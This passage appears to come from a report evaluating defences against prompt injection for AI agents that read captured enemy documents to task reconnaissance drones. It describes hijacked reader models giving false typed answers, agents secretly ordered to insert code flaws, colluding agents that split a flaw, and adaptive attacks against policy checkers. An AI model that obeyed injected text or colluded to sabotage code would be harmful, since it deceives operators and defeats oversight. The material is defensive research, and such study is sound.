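A small leak remains. If the private data happens to match the approved reply, the injected copy goes out slightly early, and an attacker who can time messages precisely could notice. This hardly matters for drone flights. The analyst should approve one flight, with a specific depot, route and time, because a button marked "allow reconnaissance" would let a hijacked model order any reconnaissance flight.

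Exact approval ensures that the agent does what the analyst agreed to, but she may still agree to the wrong thing. If the reading model has been hijacked and her screen shows only its summary, she will read that the southern depot is abandoned and that the north needs urgent attention, all in the usual calm tone of her agency's software. She won't see the annex, which would have revealed the attack.

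The screen should therefore show each answer beside the passages that support it. A hijacked model could invent a quotation or leave out an awkward one, so a conventional program should search the original text for each quotation and display the surrounding page. The program can show the analyst this text without sending it to the acting agent. She also needs at least one source that the enemy didn't supply, such as recent imagery of the depot, and enough authority to refuse a flight that a commander wants.

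Sending results only to a screen doesn't guarantee that the enemy's text stays away from the acting agent. Busy analysts will copy the model's paragraph into the agent's instructions, which carries that text across by hand and skips the verifier. A form with a few fixed choices is safer for passing results to the agent by hand, too.

An agency can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding invented proposals with known flaws to the queue, making sure none can launch a real flight, and counting how many the reviewers reject. A high approval rate on real proposals could mean that the model is accurate or that nobody is checking. Even if reviewers reject all 20 planted proposals, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, so the agency needs to keep testing. If they approve 15 of the 20, the agency should treat the layout as if no human were in it.

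## How well the split between reader and actor has held in tests

Researchers have tested the split between a reading model and an acting agent on office, web and coding tasks. These tests separated the two only in software, without putting the reader on its own machine behind a diode. The results are good evidence about the division of work, but only indirect evidence about what a physical link would add.

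Each test measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and task completion, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes. A defence that blocks everything would reduce both to zero, so neither number is very informative on its own.

### CaMeL as the starting point

In CaMeL, a 2025 system, a privileged model writes a program before any model reads untrusted text. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks for an assistant that handles office files and email, Slack messages, travel bookings and bank payments. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, an unreviewed study by the security company LaunchSafe, reports their results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind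 it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

The zero covers only wrong actions, because CaMeL explicitly leaves misleading text out of scope. If an injection made the quarantined model report that the southern depot was abandoned, and a commander read this and sent the drone north himself, the defence would still have held by CaMeL's standard.

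### A reader that writes summaries

In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a dual-model defence that passes free text from one model to the other. ORBIT is a framework for testing teams of AI agents, built on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. A quarantined model without tools summarises whatever a tool returns, and the agent with the tools sees only the summary. The quarantined model is told to ignore instructions in the text, copy out only short facts and add a warning if something looks suspicious. No program checks the summary, so if the quarantined model is hijacked, it could include the attacker's instruction.

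ORBIT can run prompt injection attacks, but the published results for this defence cover other threats:

- **Misuse:** the user asks for something harmful. On browser tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, the defence cut attack success from 36 to 9 per cent. On requests for malicious code with GPT-4o, it made little difference (11.2 and 8.8 per cent).
- **A compromised agent:** one member of a GPT-5.4 coding team has secret orders to insert a security flaw. Attack success fell from 72 to 48 per cent, though with 50 runs each the confidence intervals overlap slightly.
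- **Collusion:** two agents each insert half of a flaw. The fall from 30 to 24 per cent is within the range of chance.

Hagag and colleagues explain the malicious code result by noting that the quarantined model strips out injected instructions but preserves the meaning of the code. A faithful summary of the captured report would likewise preserve the false fuel figures. The compromised agent is a different problem because its harmful orders are in its own prompt and never pass through the reader.

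The summaries also lowered the coding team's task completion by 9.2 percentage points when no attack was present, because they left out information the agents needed.

In ORBIT, a monitor that judged each action separately cut the compromised agent's success from 72 to 12 per cent but left collusion at 30 per cent, because each colluding agent's actions looked harmless on their own. A guard in front of the drone tasking system could miss the same kind of attack if it checks one flight at a time. Three planted reports might each justify a reasonable flight but together leave the important valley unwatched.

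### A reader that returns typed answers

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) restricts the reader's answers much more tightly. Its software replaces every part of a web page that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments, with a labelled placeholder. The agent can ask the reader, a quarantined model, about a placeholder, but must first choose the type of answer: true or false, a number within a stated range, a date, or one option from a list. The agent receives the answer only if it fits the type, and never sees the reader's reasoning.

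Lists can have at most ten options, and the agent can ask at most five questions about each hidden element during a task. Five choices from ten options carry up to 16.6 bits, fewer than the 24.5 bits of the three-field form for the captured report, but numeric answers can carry more.

One test used 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, and half of the tasks needed hidden content. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it, but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. About 15 per cent of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to look through.

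The agents also completed most of 41 tasks on GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. They declared four unsolvable because the answers were free text, such as a contributor's name. When the researchers let the reader return text subject to a user's approval, the agents matched the score achieved without the defense. This fallback is secure only if users reject malicious text, and the researchers assume they do.

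The security test used 12 attacker goals from a benchmark called WASP. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 17 per cent of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 8 per cent with a warning in the prompt and none with masking. The masked agent still completed all its legitimate tasks.

The test was small, with only twelve goals. If each were one independent trial, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22 per cent. The design is better evidence than the score, because an answer that must be a date or true-or-false cannot contain a persuasive sentence.

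That argument depends on the software hiding the right parts of the page. When the researchers wrongly marked the element containing the injection as trusted, 6 per cent of attacks succeeded. They also had a model decide what to hide, using the page's structure with the text removed. By their figures, the model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7 per cent on Booking.com and about 10 per cent on GitLab.

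### Free text or fixed types

The only safeguard on ORBIT's summaries is an instruction to the model that writes them, and an attacker may have hijacked that model. Nikolić and colleagues assume the reader is already hijacked, so their typed design limits what it can return. This design is clearly safer against injected instructions, but the two studies used different tasks and attacks, so comparing their success rates doesn't show how much safer it is.

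In these tests, typed answers seem to have reduced the agent's task performance less than summaries did, even though they discard more information. The exceptions were tasks that needed a name or a passage of text. A likely reason is that a summariser has to guess which details the agent will need, whereas a typed answer responds to a specific question.

Summaries convey unexpected information better than typed answers do. If the captured report mentions a collapsed bridge, a summary can include it, but a form about fuel depots has no field for it. An agency could show summaries to analysts on a screen and send only typed answers to the acting agent.

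### An agent that remembers earlier sessions

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends CaMeL's approach to an agent that keeps results from one request to the next. A planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The software stores each result with a label for its secrecy and trustworthiness, and later planners see only a description of it, such as "fuel location from a captured report". A checker examines each plan before it runs and rejects it if untrusted data would drive an action that requires trusted data.

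The researchers ran 949 attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. With the label check off, four attacks succeeded (0.4 per cent) and the agent completed 53 per cent of tasks when not under attack. With the check on, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 29 per cent. The check typically stopped plans that used a tool's untrusted output in a more trusted action.

Girrens and Wang then split each task into two to five successive requests and planted the injections at the start. Attacks succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time without the label check and 0.2 per cent with it. Two of the successes with the check look like scoring errors, because SPA had already rejected the plan in those runs. The rate is low enough that these two may be the only successes with the check.

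These very low rates are hard to interpret because the tables don't include an undefended agent. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of injections that lie dormant. When they let planners read the stored contents, which should have made such attacks easier, the success rate rose only to 0.6 per cent.

The fall in task completion is more informative for military use, because SPA would also reject any drone flight based on an enemy document. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by setting separate trust requirements for each field, or by endorsing a value after an explicit check.

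### An attacker who adapts to the defence

LaunchSafe cites earlier work on twelve defences, most of which tried to detect injections or make models resist them. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but attackers who studied the defences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

LaunchSafe ran a small adaptive test on Progent, in which one agent is both reader and actor, and software outside the model checks each tool call against a policy. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the test used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups, repeated three times.

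Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. LaunchSafe then designed an attack to persuade the model that updates Progent's policy, and that attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The company suspects that the new wording was also less persuasive to the agent, so the lower rate may be due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence. LaunchSafe didn't try an attack optimised by computer, or one that used only actions the policy already allowed.

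The averages include office tasks on which no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the agent just answered the user's question. For banking and Slack alone, the averages are about 39 per cent without a defence, 6 per cent with Progent and 4 per cent under the adaptive attack. Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a company that builds products on this kind of defence.

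### The results together

| Defence and test | Model | Attack success: undefended → defended | Tasks completed: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | o3 | not given → 0% | 84% → 77% |
| ORBIT summaries, browser misuse | Qwen3-235B | 36% → 9% | 94.2% → 88.5% |
| ORBIT summaries, malicious code | GPT-4o | 11.2% → 8.8% | 48% → 42% |
| ORBIT summaries, compromised agent | GPT-5.4 | 72% → 48% | 55.5% → 46.5% |
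| ORBIT summaries, collusion | GPT-5.4 | 30% → 24% | 55.5% → 46.5% |
| Untrusted Content Masking, WASP | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| SPA without label check, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 nano | not given → 0.4% | not given → 53% |
| SPA with label check, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 nano | not given → 0% | not given → 29% |
| SPA without label check, several requests | GPT-5.4 nano | not given → 0.3% | not given → 62.5% |
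| SPA with label check, several requests | GPT-5.4 nano | not given → 0.2% | not given → 35.3% |
| Progent, fixed attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 2.6% | 45.2% → 25.8% |

Comparisons within a row are the safest. Each pair of SPA rows also shows the effect of the label check on the same tasks, and the Progent rows show results for two attacks on the same defence. SPA's single-request and several-request scores are less comparable, because splitting a task can change its difficulty.

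CaMeL, SPA and Progent all ran on AgentDojo, but their scores aren't comparable. They used models of very different ability, and Progent ran on only 24 of the 97 tasks. SPA's attacker knew which tools the malicious task required, while Progent used a different, fixed attack from the benchmark. LaunchSafe measured task completion during attacks, whereas the table's completion figures for ORBIT and SPA come from runs without attacks. The table therefore can't show whether CaMeL is safer than Untrusted Content Masking.

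### Failures that hardware would and would not prevent

These studies mostly assume that the enforcement software works. Nikolić and colleagues exclude attacks that take over the browser or operating system. Girrens and Wang treat SPA's policies and configuration as trusted, and LaunchSafe's attacker can't tamper with the enforcement layer. Attackers in the tests shown in the table tried to persuade models rather than break the software around them, so a diode would probably have changed few of the figures.

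A diode would make that assumption more likely to hold, because a reading model in its own enclave shares no services with the acting agent. The two would have nothing in common like the package service that OpenAI's test agents exploited.

The failures these studies report divide as follows:

| Reported failure | Would separate hardware prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An untrusted part of a page wrongly marked as trusted (6% attack success) | Yes, if all outside material can enter only through the reader's enclave |
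| A missing label that counts as trusted, which LaunchSafe reports in Microsoft's FIDES | Yes, where the port of arrival sets the label |
| CaMeL's leaks through skipped steps and error messages | Partly: a one-way link returns no errors to the reader, but the agent's visible actions can still leak |
| A false answer of the permitted type (Untrusted Content Masking) | No |
| Harmful content that survives in a summary (ORBIT, 8.8%) | No |
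| Harmful orders in the agents' own prompts (ORBIT, 48% and 24%) | No |
| Actions that Progent's checks let through (4.2% and 2.6%) | No, if a hardware guard enforced the same policy |
| Four successful attacks in SPA's banking tasks | Probably not: the plan was already fixed, so the attacker most likely supplied a value |

Hardware helps most by preventing mislabelling. A web page mixes the owner's text with strangers' text, so software has to label each part, and it sometimes gets this wrong. With a separate enclave, the wiring fixes the label once for all documents.

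The false answers matter most for the drone. Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who fully controlled the reader's answers on GitLab. Most of the attacks it found would only make the agent fail or repeat work, but two were security problems because the agent could act on the wrong project or give the wrong person access. The researchers describe these as possible outcomes and give no success rate. Every answer involved was of the permitted type, just as "northern depot" is a permitted location on the reading model's form, so a diode would deliver it unchanged.

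One weakness was that the agent checked projects one at a time and acted on the first one the reader marked as a match. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. The agency could do the same by comparing the locations that different reports give for the main fuel store, unless the enemy's report is the only one it has.

One-way hardware could also make some of these designs less useful. With masking, the agent decides what to ask as it works, so the task scores don't apply to a strictly one-way link from the reader. CaMeL and SPA are a better fit because their planners set the questions before any model reads the document, although the questions still have to reach the enclave.

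### What office and web tasks leave out

Benchmarks usually count an attack as successful if the agent does something its user never asked for, such as deleting a project or sending money to a stranger. In the captured report example, the enemy wants the agent to do its normal job in the wrong place. If the user asks where the report says the fuel is and the agent answers "the northern depot", a typical benchmark would record a completed task and no successful attack.

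Office and web tasks also contain a lot of trustworthy material. Nikolić and colleagues assume that each site's owner is honest, and half of the tasks on their purpose-built sites need no material from strangers. A captured report has no honest owner, so if masking hid everything untrusted, the agent would see only a placeholder. Only the half of the tasks that need material from strangers therefore resembles the military task.

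An enemy army also has more time and more attempts than these attackers had. It may be satisfied if the system produces nothing, but Nikolić and colleagues leave attacks on availability out of their study.

The tests also provide little evidence about material like the captured report, which is 40 pages long and may be a poor scan in another language. When a model makes an error in a web shop, the correct answer is usually known, but it may be weeks before anyone learns whether the fuel was really in the north.

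A military trial could borrow the approach of giving the attacker full control of the reader. Testers would fill in the reading model's forms with any permitted values they chose while the acting agent planned simulated flights. They would measure the harm by counting how often a drone went to the wrong depot or left the valley unwatched. They would also count how often the agent still found real fuel when the forms were filled in honestly. To measure what the hardware adds, a separate team would try to get from the reading enclave into the tasking system, first with software separation and then with a diode.
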